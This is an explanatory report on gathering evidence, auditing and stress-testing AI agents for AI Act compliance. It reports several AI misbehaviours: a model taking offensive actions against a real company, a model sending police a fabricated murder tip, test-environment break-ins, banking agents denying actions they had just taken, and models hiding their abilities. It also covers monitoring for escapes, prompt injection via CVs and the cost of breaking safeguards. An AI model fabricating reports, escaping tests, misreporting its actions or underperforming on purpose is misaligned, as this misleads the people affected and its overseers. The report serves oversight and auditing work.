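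A model that attacks a real company might have believed that the company was part of a simulation. Anthropic tested this explanation by editing one transcript to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions, so a belief that nothing was real can't fully explain its behaviour. Anthropic published the transcript so that others can build on the analysis.

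The recruitment firm can test a simpler explanation the same way. If its ranking tool lists a missing certificate as the reason for a low score, testers can add the certificate and rank the application again several times. If the score hardly changes, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

How much a model's account is worth depends on the claim.

| Claim in the evidence table | Is the model's account enough? | What else the testers need |
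|---|---|---|
| The chatbot admits to being an AI when asked | Yes, because the claim is about its answers | Nothing beyond the transcript |
| The agent's report lists every failed step | No | A state record showing which steps failed |
| The agent made no unauthorised changes | No | A full comparison of the files and database |
| The tool ranked an applicant low for the reason it gave | No | The same application with that reason removed |

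An agent's admission deserves more weight than its denial. If an agent writes that it skipped an approval, somebody should check the state record straight away. The admission could be false, since models sometimes report things they didn't do, but checking it takes little effort. Testers learn much less when an agent doesn't mention skipping an approval.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic was testing, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its job was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about the murder and had a form for witnesses. The model wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description of the killer.

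Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October, along with several others, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms. A monitor that only compared the model's actions with its instructions might therefore have found no clear violation.

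Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which cites local news. The company told the police nine days later, on 7 October. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police had not known about the tip, but then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

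Article 12 doesn't apply to this internal test, but it's a good example for the table because its aim is to use logs to identify risky situations.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Clause | Article 12, as an illustration: logs help to identify situations in which the system presents a risk |
| Single duty | Somebody finds a false submission in time to limit the harm |
| Who or what | The developer's logs and monitoring |
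| Observable sign | Time between the submission and its discovery |
| Test and pass criterion | None; this was an incident and not a planned test |
| Observation | 1 false tip: found after 72 days, reported to the police after 81, and confirmed by the police's own records |
| Claim and support | The logs contained enough to identify the tip: observed once. Monitoring finds every false submission promptly: contradicted |
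| Still unshown | How often models submitted false forms; what share of such submissions monitoring catches; whether new safeguards would catch the next one |

The logs worked, because Anthropic could find the tip and the police could match it to a record that Anthropic didn't control. The monitoring was far too slow. Throughout those 72 days, Anthropic would have passed a check that covered only whether it kept logs.

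Anthropic was searching its logs for serious incidents during the same period, but mostly for a different kind. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model if it tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It also describes scans of past transcripts for escapes and faulty test environments. The false tip may not have triggered either check, because the evaluation was supposed to use real web pages.

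The largest search covered about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. One person working full time would have needed about 77 years to spend a minute on each. Using a model is the only practical way to review that many transcripts, but one Claude model may overlook the same things as another.

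This search found all four known break-ins again and no others as severe. That is encouraging, but with only four cases the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 39.8% to 100%, and the searchers already knew what those four looked like. The police tip discovered later doesn't contradict the result, since Anthropic considers it much less severe and the search may not have included the run it came from.

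Preparing transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator, also helped Anthropic find a gap in its own search. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a group of runs with internet access. Staff noticed this in August and found the fourth break-in, which had happened in January, among the missed runs.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI introduced real-time monitoring after agents in one of its evaluations acted against real people.

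The company could test this by planting known problems in the logs. If monitors found 45 of 50 planted false submissions, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would be about 78% to 97%. The testers should also record how long each discovery took and how many harmless runs the monitors flagged.

### What to keep for an auditor

An outside team needs enough material to repeat the test and to check the original result without repeating it.

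| Item | What to keep | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Dated model name, provider and run date | A general name can later point to another model |
| Harness | Exact code version, tools, stopping rule and software environment | Two teams use different harnesses and get different scores |
| Prompts | Full text, including standing instructions | A missing line, such as a ban on submitting forms, changes what counts as a violation |
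| Settings | The values that the model's provider actually received | Khurdi's logs show a limit of 16,384 tokens, but the limit in use was 4,096 |
| Raw logs | Every message, tool call and error, including those from crashed runs | A summary leaves out the failure |
| State records | Complete copies from before and after the run | Test software deletes the environment before anyone copies it |
| Scoring code | Exact version, or the full instructions to a human or AI judge | A later version gives the same run another score |

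Somebody has to save these details when the run starts. Khurdi's software wrote its record of versions at the end of each batch, and after a pause and a crash, three merged files of early results had no such record. Nobody can now recover the exact version of the test software that produced those results, which supply the study's main estimate of how often a single audit misses damage.

Published work often leaves out much of this information. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) started with two reports whose scores differed by about ten points for what seemed to be the same model on the same coding benchmark. The reports used different harnesses, and after an afternoon of reading, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi still didn't know which score to cite.

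They then examined 12 well-known benchmark papers for five kinds of information: the benchmark's identity, the harness, the model settings, the cost and a breakdown of failures. They scored each kind 0 if it was absent, 0.5 if it was partly disclosed and 1 if it was disclosed. The eight papers on agents averaged 0.38, and the four on ordinary question-and-answer or coding tests averaged 0.66.

None of the eight agent papers disclosed the cost of running the models or identified the software environment by a digest. A digest is a code calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if the contents do. A label such as "latest" is less useful because its owner can later attach it to different software.

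One person did all the scoring, and another might have judged some papers differently. For example, the SWE-bench paper, which introduced a benchmark of real software problems, received 0 for its harness because it tested models without one. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that another scorer could have marked this as not applicable.

Their five fields also don't include raw logs or state records. A paper could score a perfect 1.0 and still give readers no way to discover that a model had made a change while saying it had refused. The fields help people repeat a test, but an auditor needs the original files to find out what happened in the original run.

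### Evaluation cards and reproducibility standards

Researchers have proposed several standard formats for this information. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting and proposes a short summary for each model. The summary lists the languages and types of input tested, the score on each benchmark, how the testers prompted the model, and any safety tests or outside risk assessments.

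They also want developers to provide a way to challenge a result and to name the team that must respond. Reports on the most capable models would include evidence from the evaluations and adversarial testing that Article 55 requires.

The example card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, has "N.A." under both safety evaluations and outside assessments. This gap is easier to see on a one-page card than in a long technical report. But "N.A." could mean that nobody ran a test, that nobody published the results, or that the test didn't apply, and an evidence table should distinguish these cases.

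Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) present a similarly named project, *Evaluation Cards*, which relies much less on developers to fill in forms that, they say, people have historically been slow to adopt. Their software collects published results and benchmark descriptions, matches different names for the same model, and shows the combined record in one view for researchers and another for policymakers. It covers 5,816 models and more than 100,000 results.

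It found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat them, such as the prompt template or the temperature. Some developers may have published these details where the software couldn't find them, but an auditor might not find them either.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results, so very few pairs could qualify as "replicated by others". Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

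Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, require authors to list every safety claim about a highly capable model, the scope of each claim, and the material reviewers would need to check it.

| Proposal | What it describes | Who supplies the information | Main gap for an evidence table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhar and colleagues, 2025 | One model's results | The developer | No field for raw logs or state records |
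| Reuel and colleagues, 2026 | Many models' results | Software, from existing sources | Can't recover what nobody published |
| Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026 | How testers ran an agent | An auditor reading the paper and its code | Scores disclosure, not whether the result is right |
| Vishwarupe and colleagues, 2026 | Each safety claim in a paper | Authors, with checks by reviewers | Covers conference papers, not companies' legal files |

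The claim list is the closest to an evidence table because it starts with the claim someone wants to make. The cards start with a score, so a reader still has to work out which legal duty the score is relevant to. A company could sensibly record the test conditions on a card and refer to it from the observation column, to avoid copying the same settings into every row.

### Hazardous and private material

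There are good reasons not to publish everything. A transcript of a model helping to design a weapon could help a real attacker, and the logs of a recruitment agent contain people's employment histories. In its October report, Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

But an auditor can check material that the public never sees. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore propose three levels of disclosure:

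- Public: anyone can get the prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, and the result can support an ordinary scientific claim.
- Controlled: a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the material, while the public gets a summary and the reasons for withholding the rest. The result can support a strong but qualified claim.
- Restricted: nobody outside can examine the material. The authors may mention the result as context, but can't use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

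Reviewers could challenge the level that authors choose, which matters because a company might call a log hazardous when it is only embarrassing. At the controlled level, the public still has to trust the panel, whose members need the right expertise and enough independence to report results that the developer dislikes.

Voluntary openness has not provided this so far, even in a favourable case. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment for the model, and outside organisations published their own evaluations, but important parts of the risk assessment remain redacted and outsiders still can't reproduce the main safety results.

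The recruitment firm has an easier task because most of its test material is harmless. It can publish the prompts, the scoring code and a set of invented applications. If it also tests on real applications, it can keep the logs from those tests in a secure place, let an auditor read them there and delete them when data protection rules require. Once it has deleted them, it should note in the table that nobody can check the original logs any more.

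The firm can also publish a digest of each private log on the day of the test. An auditor who later sees the log can recalculate the digest to confirm that nobody has changed the file since. The published digest reveals nothing about the applicants, but it doesn't prove the log was complete when the firm saved it.

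## Stress testing: how hard the test was and where its result applies

Complete logs can show that the office agent got through a 90-second storage outage without losing a file, but not that 90 seconds was a hard test. If the employer's storage usually fails for an hour at a time, the testers tried only a much easier case than the agent would normally face.

"Stress testing" also means different things in different fields. An engineer overloads a system or breaks part of it, and a security specialist attacks it. A bank supervisor describes a severe recession and calculates whether a bank would have enough capital left to survive. In a reverse stress test, the supervisor assumes the bank has failed and looks for events that could have caused it.

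These tests inform different duties in the AI Act, including Article 9, which requires providers of high-risk systems to identify and manage foreseeable risks.

| Kind of test | Example for the recruitment agent | Duty it can inform |
|---|---|---|
| Faults and unusual inputs | Storage fails during a deletion; a CV arrives as a damaged file | Article 15 (errors and faults); Article 13 (circumstances that change performance) |
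| Deliberate attack | An applicant hides an instruction to the agent in a CV | Article 15 (cybersecurity); Article 55 (adversarial testing), for the model's provider |
| Severe scenario | The model's provider goes offline with 5,000 applications waiting | Article 9; Article 55 (systemic risks), for the model's provider |
| Reverse stress test | A suitable applicant's file has gone for good: how could that happen? | Article 9; Article 14, if a cause involves the overseer |

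Bank stress testing doesn't transfer completely to AI agents. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that agents have no equivalent of the capital a bank uses to absorb losses. If an agent deletes a file, for example, no reserve can restore it. They also warn that if many firms build on the same model, one fault can hit all of them at once, which a test of one firm's agent would miss. Their figures are illustrative and don't show how likely this is, but a firm that tests only its own agent should report that its test doesn't cover this risk.

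### Working backwards from a failure

To run a reverse stress test, the recruitment firm's testers would start with the missing file and list possible causes. The agent might mistake two applicants with the same name for duplicates. The approval service might time out, and the harness might treat the missing reply as approval. A manager might approve 40 deletions without reading them. Each cause would then get its own test and its own row, the first for the model, the second for the safeguard and the third for the overseer.

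However, a tester who searches for weaknesses across 20 types of task will probably find one where the agent looks weak only by chance. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by searching half of the tasks for a weak spot, settling on a description of it, and then testing that description, unchanged, on the other half.

Xu and colleagues tried this on 80 customer-service tasks with three ways of organising an agent. With one small model, adding a planning and checking step raised success by 3.75 percentage points on the first 40 tasks but made no difference on the other 40. The search also suggested types of task where the advantage weakened, but the description of those types changed too much when they resampled the data to be reliable. With only 40 tasks for confirmation, the study could easily have missed a real effect, and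 they don't treat the result as evidence that the setups are equally good or safe.

If the recruitment firm finds that its agent deletes the wrong file when two applicants share a name, it should likewise write new cases with shared names to estimate how often this happens.

### How hard did the testers try?

Two firms could both write "no attack succeeded" after very different tests.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
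|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 hidden instructions | 5,000 hidden instructions, across 40 CVs |
| Tools | None | Software that rewrites each failed attack |
| Skill | An intern with no security training | Two specialists in attacks on language models |
| Time | One afternoon | Two weeks |
| Knowledge of the system | Same as an applicant | Full instructions and harness code |
| Reason for stopping | End of the day | Budget fixed in advance |

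Firm A has learned that its agent ignores crude attacks. Suppose one attack in 200 would get through. A test with ten independent attempts would miss the weakness about 95% of the time, while one with 5,000 would almost certainly find it. An applicant may need only one success, so the kind and number of attacks tried belong in the observation column beside the result.

The cost of an attack is a convenient summary of the effort behind it. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Two models' safeguards held, and attacks costing less than $300 broke the other two. A buyer can compare $300 with what a real attacker might spend, which isn't possible with a verdict such as "robust". When a model's safeguards hold, the result should also include the amount spent on attacking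 them, because surviving a $500 attack is much weaker evidence of security than surviving a $500,000 one.

### What Appendix 3.2 asks for

Testers of dangerous capabilities have a similar problem. A model may fail a hacking task because it lacks the skill, or because the testers gave it too little time, the wrong tools or a confusing prompt. Weak elicitation of this kind makes a model look safer than it is.

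Appendix 3.2 of the Code of Practice (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) therefore calls for "at least" state-of-the-art elicitation. Signatories must minimise the risk that tests underestimate the model's capabilities and the risk that the model deceives the testers, for instance by underperforming on purpose. Its examples of elicitation include changing how much computing power the model can use while answering, giving it better tools or scaffolding (the part of the harness that organises its work), rewriting prompts and fine-tuning.

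It also requires testers to match, at a minimum, the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario concerned and the expected conditions of use, such as the tools that customers will connect. A test of whether a model could help an amateur make a weapon therefore needs less elicitation than a test of whether it could help a well-funded group.

Appendix 3.2 doesn't quantify either comparison. The Code's rules on protecting models from theft describe an attacker much more precisely, as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. An evidence table could describe the assumed misuser in the same way. It should also date the entry, because "state of the art" will be a more demanding standard next year.

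Other appendices cover the remaining parts of test effort. When the decision to accept a risk depends on safeguards, Appendix 3.3 requires testing those safeguards under attack. Appendix 3.4 calls for qualified testers, enough computing power for repeat runs, and access to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. It also describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

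### Eight developers against one requirement

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the published reports of eight developers with the text of Appendix 3.2. Its table has details for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but reads "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

The table's cell for GPT-5, for example, lists OpenAI's pass@12 results on hacking exercises under extra computing. Pass@12 counts an exercise as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. The cell also notes that OpenAI reported using specially trained versions of the model, such as ones that don't refuse requests, but didn't specify which evaluations used them.

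Google DeepMind's cell has more numbers. The company allowed 10 to 50 attempts in its hacking tests. On machine-learning research tasks, it used either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, about 32 hours in total either way.

The cells record what the developers reported about their methods, not how the models behaved or whether the effort was enough. An evidence table could take the following row from the GPT-5 cell.

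| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Clause | Code of Practice, Appendix 3.2: at least state-of-the-art elicitation |
| Who or what | OpenAI's testing of GPT-5 |
| Observation | OpenAI reported up to 12 attempts per hacking exercise, and tool use |
| Claim and support | OpenAI described some of its elicitation: observed once, in one published report |
| Still unshown | Whether this matched a real attacker; which tests used models that don't refuse; what the model could do with more attempts |

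A "Not Mentioned" entry is weak evidence that a developer failed to test. The Code is voluntary, and signatories give their detailed evaluation records to the AI Office on request. They don't have to publish these records, only summaries where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A developer could do everything in Appendix 3.2 and still be marked "Not Mentioned", although outsiders would have no reason to believe it had done the work.

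### What newer reports have changed

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) repeated the exercise in July, using evidence up to 3 June and adding the French developer Mistral. Five of the nine developers now have something in the cell. Meta's cell, previously empty, is now one of the fullest, while xAI's has a single line about versions of its model with safeguards removed. The cells for DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral are marked "Not Mentioned".

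The new cells contain more detail, but the numbers are still hard to compare. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Anthropic reported the average success rate for one attempt, while Meta reported results for one attempt and for up to 30. A model that solves each exercise in 10% of attempts would score 10% with one attempt, 72% with 12 and 96% with 30, so a score means little without the number of attempts.

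Listing a technique doesn't show that it helped, either. Google DeepMind's cell lists giving Gemini 3.1 Pro extra computing through a mode called Deep Think, but the model did significantly worse on the hacking tests in that mode than without it. Most of the other techniques in the cell come from a report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, which the newer model's documentation refers to.

The most important omission may be that none of the cells describes training a model to do better at the dangerous task itself, as opposed to removing its refusals. Appendix 3.2 lists fine-tuning, and in Taylor and colleagues' experiment with models that hid their abilities, training on a single correct example restored the hidden performance.

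Outside checks are also limited. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of an independent review of internal safety evaluations at any of the nine developers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that the longest continuous access they gave an outside evaluator before release was between two and three weeks. That is at most 15 business days, while the Code gives 20 as an example, though evaluators can do some of the preparation and analysis without access to the model.

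Even a completed table cell leaves out most of what another team would need. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with a checklist for chemical and biological tests. None of these reports gave full details of elicitation or specified which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

### The same model in five harnesses

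Appendix 3.2 treats the harness as part of a test's strength. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) found that the harness also affected whether an agent in a simulated bank followed ordinary rules.

The bank's manual had 40 sections and 11 families of rules, most of them based on EU law. For example, customers can withdraw from a consumer credit agreement within 14 days, and staff must not reveal that they have reported a suspicious transfer. Some rules were stricter than the law, so a violation in the study is a breach of the manual but not necessarily of the law.

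Four open models of moderate size each worked in five harnesses:

- Pipeline: the software looks up all the facts first, and the model returns a list of actions and a message.
- Tool loop: the model chooses one action at a time, with the full manual in its instructions.
- Policy by search: the same loop, but the model has to search for the relevant sections of the manual.
- Long memory: the tool loop with 80 harmless entries of customer history added.
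- Reviewer: the tool loop with a second copy of the same model, which checks each message and each action that would change an account, and can block it.

The test had 156 cases, made from 39 situations, each with two wordings and two levels of pressure. Each model handled every case once in every harness, for 3,120 runs in total. Software scored each run from the log of executed actions and the messages sent. It counted a violation if the agent did something forbidden, and an over-refusal if it failed to do something required. The simulated bank never blocked forbidden actions, so they always took effect.

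The table shows the percentage of cases with neither kind of error.

| Harness | Qwen3.8 Flash Next | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 91.7 | 88.5 | 93.6 | 88.5 | 90.5 |
| Tool loop | 89.7 | 84.6 | 92.3 | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| Policy by search | 82.1 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 87.8 | 87.3 |
| Long memory | 88.5 | 85.9 | 91.7 | 87.8 | 88.5 |
| Reviewer | 93.6 | 92.9 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 92.1 |
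| Best minus worst | 11.5 | 8.3 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 4.8 |

Qwen ranked first with the reviewer and last when it had to search for the rules. A bank that chose it on the first result and then deployed it with a search tool would have picked the lowest-ranked of the four models for that job. The ranks are uncertain because the intervals of neighbouring models overlap. The test of whether harness effects differ between models was also inconclusive (p = 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05). Huyut cites two earlier studies that found the harness had little effect on average, which is compatible with a large effect on a particular model.

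The reviewer reduced violations from 60 of 624 runs (9.6%) to 40 (6.4%), a cut of 33%. It prevented 24 violations, but four new ones appeared in cases that had none without it. Over-refusals didn't increase. The agent read about 1.8 times as much text, which is a small drawback if violations have serious consequences.

But the reviewer made no difference to accuracy on the rule on credit withdrawals, where agents got only 67% of cases right with or without it. Agents often miscounted the 14 days, and the reviewer, a second copy of the same model, probably did too. A few lines of ordinary code could count them correctly.

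In about 26% of the violations, two AI judges agreed that the agent had denied to the customer what it had just done. The scripted customer's reply may have encouraged these denials, so the figure is approximate. As with Llama's false refusals in AgentRelBench, these violations were visible only in the record of the agent's actions.

The study also shows how much a result depends on the difficulty of the test. In a first trial, where customers stated the number of days themselves and the manual had only 11 sections, every harness got at least 97.3% of cases right. Huyut then used calendar dates, a longer manual and customers who pushed back, and the date errors appeared.

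The models had their reasoning mode turned off, so stronger systems may count days better. The study also doesn't bear directly on Articles 12 to 15, because a bank's customer-service agent isn't in itself a high-risk system. Its lesson still applies to the recruitment agent's evidence table, where the "who or what" column should name the model and harness together, with a version for each. A row that reads "Qwen3.8 Flash Next complied in 93.6% of cases" is too broad and should add "with a same-model reviewer and the full manual in its instructions".

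### Are extreme scenarios worth testing?

Testers often invent situations that few users will meet, so that they can find failures before users do. The Future of Life Institute argues that standard evaluations often reveal only a model's "default, surface-level behavior". A storage failure in the middle of a deletion may occur once in 1,000 recruitment rounds, so a firm that waits for it to happen will learn about it from a customer.

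Critics reply that a failure in an artificial setting reveals little about what happens in use. For dangerous capabilities, CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends testing how a model's performance changes a credible path to harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls for measuring how much more harm a person could do with a model than with conventional tools. Trials that measure this are slow and expensive, and the Future of Life Institute found none for the flagship models in its July index.

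Testers can also make ordinary tests more realistic. AISI based RealityTest, released in June 2026, on how real users ask whether they are talking to an AI, in five languages and in both text and speech. COMPL-AI's 74 questions on the same subject came from ChatGPT. Realistic tests may also be harder for a model to recognise as tests than outlandish scenarios are.

Nagaraj and Lee adapt a formula from bank lending that helps to show why the two sides disagree. Expected harm is the probability of a harmful action, multiplied by its severity and by how much it affects. Suppose storage fails during a deletion in one round in 1,000, and the agent then loses all 60 applications half the time. The average loss is 0.03 applications per round. If the agent also loses a single application in 1% of ordinary rounds, that adds only 0.01. The rare event does three times as much damage, which supports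 extreme testing. But the stress test measures only how often the agent loses the applications once storage has failed. The rate of storage failures has to come from records of real outages, and without it nobody can tell which problem is worse.

Passing a hard test doesn't guarantee passing an easier one. In the banking study, impatient customers and a reminder about satisfaction targets raised the violation rate only from 8.8% to 9.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The same agents regularly miscounted 14 days, their most common mistake, and a firm that tested only how they handled pressure would have missed it.

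So extreme and ordinary tests need different wording. The figures in these examples are invented.

| Test and result | Wording for the row | Still unshown |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme scenario, failed | "The agent can lose files if storage fails during a deletion: 5 of 10 simulated failures." | How often storage fails during real deletions |
| Extreme scenario, passed | "The agent lost no files in 40 simulated storage failures of up to one hour." | Longer failures; other faults; mistakes in ordinary work |
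| Ordinary work, sampled at random | "The agent lost files in 3 of 300 past recruitment rounds." | Rare events that didn't occur in the sample |

The Code's definition of external validity suggests adding an entry on how the test environment differed from real use. For the storage test, the firm might write that it used copies of old applications, that no manager was working at the time, and that the storage came back with every file intact. The last difference may matter most, because real storage failures sometimes damage files.
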